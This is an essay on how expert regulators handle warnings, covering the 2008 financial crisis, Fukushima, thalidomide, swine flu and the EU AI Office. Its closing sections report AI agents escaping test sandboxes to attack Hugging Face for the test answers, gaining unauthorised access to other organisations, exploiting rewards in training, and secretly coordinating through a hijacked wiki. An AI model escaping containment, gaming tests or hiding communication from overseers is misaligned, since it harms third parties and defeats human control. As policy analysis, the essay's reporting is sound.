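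Other regulators had the same trouble. The investment bank Bear Stearns had assets worth 38 times its capital, so a fall of less than 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital. The SEC could have required the bank to reduce its borrowing but did not. AIG's overall supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose position a former director compared to that of "a gnat on an elephant". The office could not understand the company, so more legal authority would not have helped.

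### The warning also came from an independent agency

Few voters were paying attention to interest-rate swaps in 1998, so officials had hardly any public alarm to resist. Insulation from public pressure could not prevent officials from being overconfident, and there was little outside pressure to correct a mistake.

The case is still weak evidence against independence. The CFTC was also independent, so Born could publish her questions without the Treasury's consent. That is why the bill to require that consent mattered so much to her. Her opponents were not all insulated, since the president could dismiss Rubin at will. Insulated officials were on both sides, and the side with more prestige and better access to Congress won. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against letting one expert view dominate.

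Independence did not guarantee dissent, either. The CFTC's warning depended heavily on Born's judgement and term of office. The agency had granted the exemptions in 1993 and concluded that year that the rules needed no fundamental change. It questioned those rules under Born, then proposed a broader exemption after she left.

The derivatives episode complicates the case for a risk-priority body like Breyer's, which would make agencies' methods consistent. If every agency had used the Fed's assumptions about derivatives in 1998, the CFTC might not have issued its concept release. A central body for AI could reduce that danger by publishing minority estimates beside its own. It should also have no power to stop another agency from asking companies for information, since answering the questions in Born's release would have been a small burden even if the market had proved safe.

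## The tsunami warnings at Fukushima Daiichi

Japan's nuclear regulator was much less independent than the Federal Reserve. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. That ministry promoted nuclear power, so a NISA official who closed a reactor for repairs would be obstructing his own ministry's policy. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

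The public, by contrast, had little influence over NISA. The agency published nothing about its evaluations of the tsunami defences at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and kept no records of them, according to the report of an inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that the defences had been questioned, but people living nearby did not, so they could not demand better ones.

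### From 3.1 metres to 15.7

The government's own inquiry traced the plant's defences in a chapter of its interim report, *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011). TEPCO put the seawater pumps on ground 4 metres above sea level and the reactor buildings at 10 metres. A wave above 4 metres could stop the pumps that cooled the reactors, and one above 10 metres could also disable the emergency generators. Estimates of the largest likely wave rose over the years.

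| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m, later 6.1 m |
| 2008 | Model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | More than 9 m |
| 2008 | Government earthquake assessment of 2002 | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2011 | The actual flood | About 14 m |

A committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers produced the 2002 method. TEPCO raised its pumps to match the result and reported to NISA in March 2002, but NISA gave no specific instructions in reply. That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a large tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench off the north-east coast, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded such an event.

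In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued new guidelines that covered even very unlikely tsunamis, and NISA asked operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO's engineers decided they had to use the 2002 assessment. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, uses court records to reconstruct what followed. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, and the engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, told them to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old height in the meantime. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart", and his group manager saw the decision as "buying time".

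Other researchers had modelled the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. TEPCO ran their model in 2008 and got a tsunami height of more than 9 metres. At a meeting of a regulatory panel in June 2009, the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura called it "unacceptable" that nobody had addressed the Jogan tsunami, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). NISA accepted TEPCO's interim safety report the next month, on the understanding that work on Jogan would continue. TEPCO's full report had been due that June, but the company postponed it to January 2016 and NISA did not stop it.

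On 3 March 2011 TEPCO asked the earthquake headquarters' secretariat to reword a draft that seemed to imply that earthquakes like Jogan had happened often. On 7 March, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO showed NISA the 15.7-metre result at a meeting. Masaru Kobayashi, the NISA official who had called the meeting, remembered it as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

### Captured or merely weak?

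Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, for example when officials depend on companies for information or share their belief that the technology is safe.

The Diet commission concluded that this had happened in Japan. Its best example was that NISA told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all electricity, then asked them to write a report justifying that decision. NISA failed to answer several requests for the evidence, so the commission had to use parliament's legal power to get it. When regulators began in 2010 to favour binding rules on severe accidents, the power companies' association lobbied them to slow down.

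The government inquiry put more weight on incompetence. NISA had been too busy with immediate problems to build its expertise. The group that revised the earthquake guidelines between 2001 and 2006 included seismologists but no tsunami specialists. Officials also feared that a stricter rule would amount to admitting that the old ones were inadequate, which would be awkward because the government had defended them in court. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, put more emphasis on complacency. Its head, Yukiya Amano, wrote that Japan was unprepared because it considered its plants safe (World Nuclear News, *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, 2015).

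These explanations overlap, and the Diet commission thought that a lack of expertise had led to capture. But incompetence alone does not easily explain why NISA ordered nothing even though it had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all the plant's electricity. Understanding this danger required no special knowledge of tsunamis. More experts would probably not have been enough while the agency was unwilling to impose costs on the industry.

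The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture and called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". The cultural explanation is less convincing, because American financial regulators were just as deferential before 2008.

The regulators still worried about the public's reaction even though the public was kept uninformed. In 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission began to revise its emergency guidelines to match new international standards. It held back partly because new precautions might alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe. Officials' fear of public alarm thus helped to prevent useful rules, which is a different problem from the wasteful, fear-driven rules that Kuran and Sunstein wanted to stop.

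### Four centuries of records

The inquiries also disagreed about the civil engineers' method. The Diet commission objected that power companies had been improperly involved in developing it and that NISA had adopted it without checking its validity. The government inquiry called it an excellent way to estimate wave heights but faulted its reliance on well-documented tsunamis, which limited it to the past 300 or 400 years. According to a leaked copy of the IAEA's report, described by International Business Times, the agency complained that TEPCO had never fully assessed the plant's weaknesses with the probabilistic methods it recommended.

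The earthquake headquarters later estimated that earthquakes like the one in 2011 occur every 600 years on average, so a 400-year record is too short to rule them out. If they strike at random, there is about a 51% chance that such a record contains none, and about a 6% chance that one will strike during a plant's 40-year life. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who supported the 2002 assessment, had argued before the accident that the short record gave no reason to dismiss the danger off Fukushima.

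Other officials had discounted the same evidence. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the inquiry's final report, describes how, between 2003 and 2006, a government disaster council chose which earthquakes to prepare for. Many of its experts wanted to include areas with no recorded large earthquake, but the council left out the possible earthquake off Fukushima. Its staff explained that the law required disaster plans for any earthquake the council listed, and that such an obligation needed persuasive evidence.

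That is a sensible standard for making an entire coast prepare for a disaster, but the council had no milder response for weaker evidence. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it could only ban a model or do nothing.

In its one estimate of probability, TEPCO used the civil engineers' research to put the chance of a wave above the plant's design height at roughly one in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. Yet analysts had put the chance of core damage from causes inside the plant, such as broken equipment, at about one in a million per reactor each year. If only one in ten such waves led to a meltdown, tsunamis would have been ten times as likely to damage a core as all the internal causes combined.

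### What could anyone have known in 2008?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely from the start than those who weren't, even when the outcome was false. Anyone who reads TEPCO's 2008 calculation today knows about the 2011 tsunami and is prone to the same error.

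The Diet commission wrote that the direct causes of the accident were all foreseeable. The government inquiry gives more support to the hindsight objection. The seismologists it interviewed largely agreed that nobody in their field had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. They had been divided over whether even a magnitude 8 tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. Kawata (2016) adds that people in the affected area firmly expected the next earthquake to be about magnitude 7.5 and to occur off Miyagi, the prefecture to the north. A TEPCO survey in 2009 and 2010 found no sand from the Jogan tsunami in the south of Fukushima prefecture, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

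The match between the 15.7-metre estimate and the actual flood was partly luck. TEPCO's contractor had taken a model of an earthquake further north and moved it south to Fukushima. The real earthquake was much larger and seems to have combined two types that scientists had studied separately. After the accident, Shimazaki withdrew the theory that had led him to expect a tsunami earthquake there. The engineers' testimony also needs some caution, because they gave it years later, knowing what had happened.

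But some of the evidence dates from before the accident. TEPCO's staff had made the calculations and started to plan defences in 2008, and Okamura had objected in 2009. The IAEA reported that analyses between 2007 and 2009 had pointed to a wave of about 15 metres, and that TEPCO and NISA had delayed because they wanted further studies (quoted in Business Standard). The IAEA also found that TEPCO took no interim measures and that NISA required none.

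The fair test is whether the evidence available justified some action, even if nobody could predict the wave. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official in 2008 gave the 2002 assessment a one in ten chance of being right and thought that, if it was, the plant had a 5% chance of a disastrous flood over the next 30 years. The overall chance was then 0.5%, so if a meltdown would cost $100 billion, the expected loss was $500 million before discounting. A loss of that size might not justify a long seawall, but it would easily justify watertight doors, spare batteries and a generator on higher ground. When the flood came, the plant had no stock of the batteries, air compressors and power-supply vehicles that its workers needed.

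By this test, NISA and TEPCO missed a warning, although it was much less certain than the 15.7-metre figure now makes it seem. It was reasonable to commission research, but unreasonable to leave the plant unprotected until the research was finished.

### Judges disagree too

Thousands of evacuees sued TEPCO and the state. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident even if it was not negligent, so rulings against TEPCO do not by themselves show that it should have acted on the warnings. The state's liability depended on whether NISA should have forced TEPCO to act and whether doing so would have prevented the accident.

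Three of the first four appeal rulings went against the state, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in June 2022. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the earthquake in the 2002 assessment would probably not have kept the water out, because the actual earthquake was far larger. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident. The majority's reasoning does not settle whether officials should have foreseen the danger, and it applies better to a seawall than to cheaper precautions.

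Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court dismissed a claim against the state by 221 evacuees, who had sought 2.9 billion yen from the state and TEPCO. The court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, according to 张's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). Another 176 evacuees dropped their claims against the state when they settled with TEPCO in August, The Japan Times reported in *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

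Courts have also disagreed about TEPCO's former executives. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act on the warnings. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the danger clearly enough to be liable. The same year, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two executives in a criminal case. The acquittals show only that prosecutors did not prove a crime, and proving a crime is much harder than showing that a regulator should have asked for watertight doors.

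### A regulator outside the ministry

The Diet commission wanted a new regulator that was independent of the industry, politics and the bodies that promoted nuclear power. It also wanted the regulator to disclose its decision-making to parliament and to bar staff from returning to those bodies. Parliament amended the government's bill to give the regulator more independence and passed it on 20 June 2012, about two weeks before the commission reported (Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*).

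The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission that September. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to fixed terms with parliament's consent. It is under the environment ministry rather than the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and it can make old reactors meet new standards. Shimazaki was one of its first commissioners.

Amano wrote in 2015 that the reform had given regulators clearer responsibilities and greater authority (quoted in Vande Putte, Ulrich and Burnie 2015, a critical analysis for Greenpeace). The NRA's later decisions are better evidence of change than its legal powers, because NISA probably would not have made them. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at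 Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

The NRA has still faced political pressure. In 2023 the government wanted to let some reactors run for more than 60 years, and the commissioners approved the change to the safety rules by four votes to one, although Japanese regulators usually decide such matters by consensus. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said no new scientific finding justified the change. The lack of another meltdown is weak evidence of the NRA's success, because most of Japan's reactors have been idle for most of the time since 2011.

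The regulator also still depends on what companies tell it. In September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned after a scandal over tampered earthquake data (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026). Moving a regulator out of the ministry that promotes an industry makes it easier for officials to act on bad news, but they need their own measurements, inspections and protected informants to find out what a company has hidden.

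## Thalidomide and the 1976 swine flu vaccination: an expert success and an expert false alarm

In 1960 and 1961 a government reviewer kept thalidomide, a harmful sedative, off the American market. In 1976 leading influenza experts persuaded the president to offer everyone in the country a vaccine against a swine flu pandemic that never came. These two cases help balance those of the financial and nuclear regulators who missed warnings. Such failures are easy to find because disasters followed, and studying them alone would suggest that expert agencies always do too little.

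### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day deadline

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. It seemed so harmless that West Germans could buy it without a prescription, Warsh (2018) writes, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 people were taking about a million doses a day, according to OpenMind. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in America. The FDA expected a routine case and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier.

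The law required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe, but it also put pressure on slow reviewers by letting a company start selling if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kelsey recalled this happening at least once. The agency had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

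Kelsey and two colleagues found problems throughout the application. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a chemist noticed mistakes in the translations from German, and a pharmacologist objected that animals absorb thalidomide poorly, so the animal tests were a weak guide to its effects on people. Kelsey thought many of the doctors' reports read like advertisements. She had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she could declare the application incomplete, and the 60 days restarted each time Merrell resubmitted it. She asked for "better evidence", and when more studies arrived she rejected those too.

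Merrell wanted to start selling thalidomide before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and its representative repeatedly pressed Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, to approve it. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for a long time, which Merrell had never mentioned to her. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which nobody had studied. Late that year doctors abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell later withdrew its application.

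Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. At least 17 were American, partly because Merrell had given doctors more than 2 million tablets for supposed trials, which did not need the FDA's approval.

Insulation helped Kelsey because she was a career official whose superiors did not give in to Merrell. The burden of proof probably mattered at least as much. Kelsey could wait because Merrell had not shown that its drug was safe, while Japan's nuclear officials wanted strong evidence of danger before they would order defences.

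She was also lucky. A reviewer with a large backlog might have missed the deadline, but this was only her first or second application (accounts differ). She had not predicted the birth defects, and the decisive evidence came from patients in countries that had approved the drug. An AI regulator who delayed a model could not count on learning from other countries in this way, because a cyberattack or an engineered virus might spread beyond the country that allowed the model.

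### The scandal that changed drug law

In July 1962 a newspaper story made Kelsey a national heroine. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his reform bill was in trouble. Within three months of the story, both chambers of Congress had passed a drug law without a dissenting vote. The law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval and generally required researchers to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs.

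The danger from thalidomide was real, and the reforms that followed still shape how the FDA approves drugs. Yet the episode looks much like an availability cascade, with frightening pictures followed by a vote that no politician wanted to oppose. A body designed only to resist public alarm might have blocked the reforms.

The alarm also helped pass provisions that had little to do with the disaster, such as a test of effectiveness. Thalidomide did put people to sleep, so that test would not have kept it off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, although critics pointed out that the decline had begun earlier. Patients who go without a useful drug because a reviewer was too cautious rarely find out, so excessive caution does not cause a similar scandal.

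### From private guesses to a national programme

The swine flu programme began with an outbreak among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructs what followed from documents and interviews. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had caught a swine flu virus related to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but only 13 had fallen ill, and searches found no spread beyond the camp.

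Many experts expected a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, a pattern he drew from only three outbreaks. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued about the figures in the meeting.

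One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote in a memo that a pandemic was a "strong possibility", and he treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the decision to vaccinate people had no such deadline.

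As the warning moved up the government, a private guess of a 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic became a near certainty in five days. Health Secretary David Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official told him the probability was "unknown". Later that morning Mathews wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

Mathews had also merged the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If there was a 10% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that any pandemic would be that deadly, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was one in 500. That risk might still have justified buying vaccine, but officials would have had an estimate to revise.

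On 24 March President Ford invited a group of scientists to the White House and asked for a show of hands on the plan, which everyone supported. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. One of the scientists later regretted staying silent. Alexander was not there because the officials who drew up the invitation list had not proposed him. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and that evening CBS News reported that some doctors and health officials opposed it privately but were afraid to say so.

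Kuran and Sunstein describe this kind of silence, but here it arose among experts when the public was not demanding a vaccine, so protecting officials from public alarm would not have helped. Neustadt and Fineberg found that several supporters also had their own reasons to welcome the programme, such as wanting to show the value of preventive medicine.

### Forty million injections

Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and who would pay if patients sued. Less than two weeks later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. Some deaths soon after vaccination were bound to happen by chance. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, but he gave the figure only after the scare had started.

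In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis. Other cases followed, and on 16 December the government halted the programme. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Apart from one case in Missouri, the only new cases of swine flu had been caught from pigs.

Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times as likely. The risk was only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was one in 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people.

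The original decision may have been reasonable despite these harms. At that death rate, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented half of the deaths in a similar pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved more lives than it took, on average, as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%. In March, nearly all the advisers thought the chance was higher than that. By December, there had been no new outbreak for months, and the chance had presumably fallen.

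Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine but delayed mass injections until a set trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to ask experts for probabilities or, failing that, to ask Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. CDC staff had rejected stockpiling because flu could cross the country by air while people waited two weeks for the vaccine to take effect. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak.

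Hindsight affects this argument too. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his classic study, Fischhoff (2003) reports that learning an outcome changes which facts people consider relevant. Alexander's question looks crucial now, but some of the other advisers barely remembered it. If a pandemic had killed thousands while the vaccine sat in refrigerators, investigators might have blamed Alexander for the delay.

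Ford said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution". Alexander was also being cautious in not wanting to inject 200 million people unnecessarily. Ford could not have used a precautionary rule to choose between these two kinds of caution.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published a collection of missed warnings in 2001. Its editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts. Most of the cases came from a few works.

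They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. For that evidence, they used reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Love Canal |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
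| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Alar |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin had to carry a warning label because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that does not apply to people. The other genuine false alarms were the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu programme. That programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that the 4,100 or so lawsuits that followed probably cost about as much again. Even so, they doubt the programme was an overreaction, given what scientists knew in 1976.

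The list conflicts with Kuran and Sunstein's account, because it treats Love Canal as a real risk and does not count Alar as a false alarm. But the survey's method is open to serious objections. Responding to an earlier version in *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the survey counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

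It is also very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If 16 of the 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all 16, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from four to 20.

The definition also leaves out Breyer's main concern, excessive spending on small but real risks, because a rule that saves anyone does not count as a false alarm, whatever it costs. The survey is therefore good evidence that critics are often too quick to call a danger imaginary, but it provides little evidence about whether regulators spend money well.

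### Why the cases give no error rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their survey cannot establish this, because its 88 cases are alleged false alarms rather than a random sample of decisions. The agency also chose its cases of missed warnings separately, because they were missed warnings.

Suppose an expert body assesses 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. It acts on 40 of the real ones and misses ten, or 20%. It also acts on 95 of the 950 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 10%, and dismisses the other 855. A historian of disasters would find the ten missed warnings, and a critic of regulation would find the 95 false alarms. Each could write a convincing book about those errors without showing that the body was right about 895 of the 1,000 warnings.

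Although this body is usually right, most of its interventions would be false alarms because real dangers are rare among the warnings it receives. The same could be true of a competent AI regulator.

Historians also tend to overlook successful prevention, which usually looks the same as a danger that was never real. Kelsey's success is an exception, because the drug she held back caused birth defects in countries that had approved it.

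Kelsey's case and the swine flu programme show that experts can stop a danger the public has not noticed, but can also frighten one another into needless action. The two cases do not show how often either happens. To estimate that, researchers would need a complete record of the warnings an agency received, including the ones it dismissed. A new AI regulator could start such a record on its first day, noting for each warning the estimated probability, the decision and the evidence that would change that decision.

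## The European AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union already has a regulator that could keep such a record, the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models. A panel of scientists advises it and can formally warn it about a dangerous model. The first test came quickly because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer.

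### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI according to its use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have separate rules because one model can do thousands of tasks. The strictest of these rules cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their developers to test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them.

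The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To estimate the total, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, though hardly more dangerous.

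The threshold's advantage over cost-benefit analysis is that nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before the duties apply, and a developer can work out in advance whether they will. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less of it. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model as having such risk.

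The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a type of EU law that it writes alone. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This power is useful for a technology that develops quickly, but a Commission under pressure from industry could use it to exempt more models.

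### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. Its staff are Commission officials, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is the politician in charge. After revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in widely used software, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity. Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

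Since August the Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

The Office therefore has most of the powers that an AI version of Breyer's group would need to obtain evidence, but it still depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

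### Sixty experts and the qualified alert

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. It has 60 members, the maximum that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three members. The Commission chooses members from people who answer a public call. Most members work at universities, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge.

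Members of the scientific panel may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they publish their financial and other interests. But their terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, so they have much less reason to worry about displeasing anyone.

The rules on conflicts of interest also cannot prevent shared assumptions. Yoshua Bengio sits on this panel, co-chairs the UN's panel and leads the International AI Safety Report. If all three gave the same warning, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, as the IMF's agreement with the Fed was before 2008.

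The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but a majority of the whole panel must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

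The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert or close it. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start when it has that information. If it acts, it may question the developer, evaluate the model or require changes. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's permission.

If a third of its members support the request, the panel can also ask the Office to obtain documents from a company. If the Office refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, only the member leading the task and two colleagues can see the documents. Most members voting on an alert may therefore have to rely on three colleagues' account of the evidence.

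No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. The panel may still have issued one, because alerts go to the Office through a secure channel and the regulation does not expressly require anyone to announce them.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

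OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other had not been released.

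The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw models reaching the internet from the sandbox. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

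Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

In another case, which came to light in September, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover, and that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Commission has acknowledged receiving an incident report on the wiki but would not give the date. It is unclear whether OpenAI also filed one about Hugging Face.

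The date matters because the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines. OpenAI has signed the code, which is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the wiki agents stole anything or did measurable damage, so neither deadline clearly applied. But a regulator worried about future catastrophes would still want to know that agents had coordinated in secret for two months.

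### Questions first, investigations later

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 9 October it had written to developers worldwide of the most advanced models, asking among other things whether the models ran in environments they could not escape. That day Virkkunen held a special meeting with the scientific panel. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that she considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents.

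The panel then helped write further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

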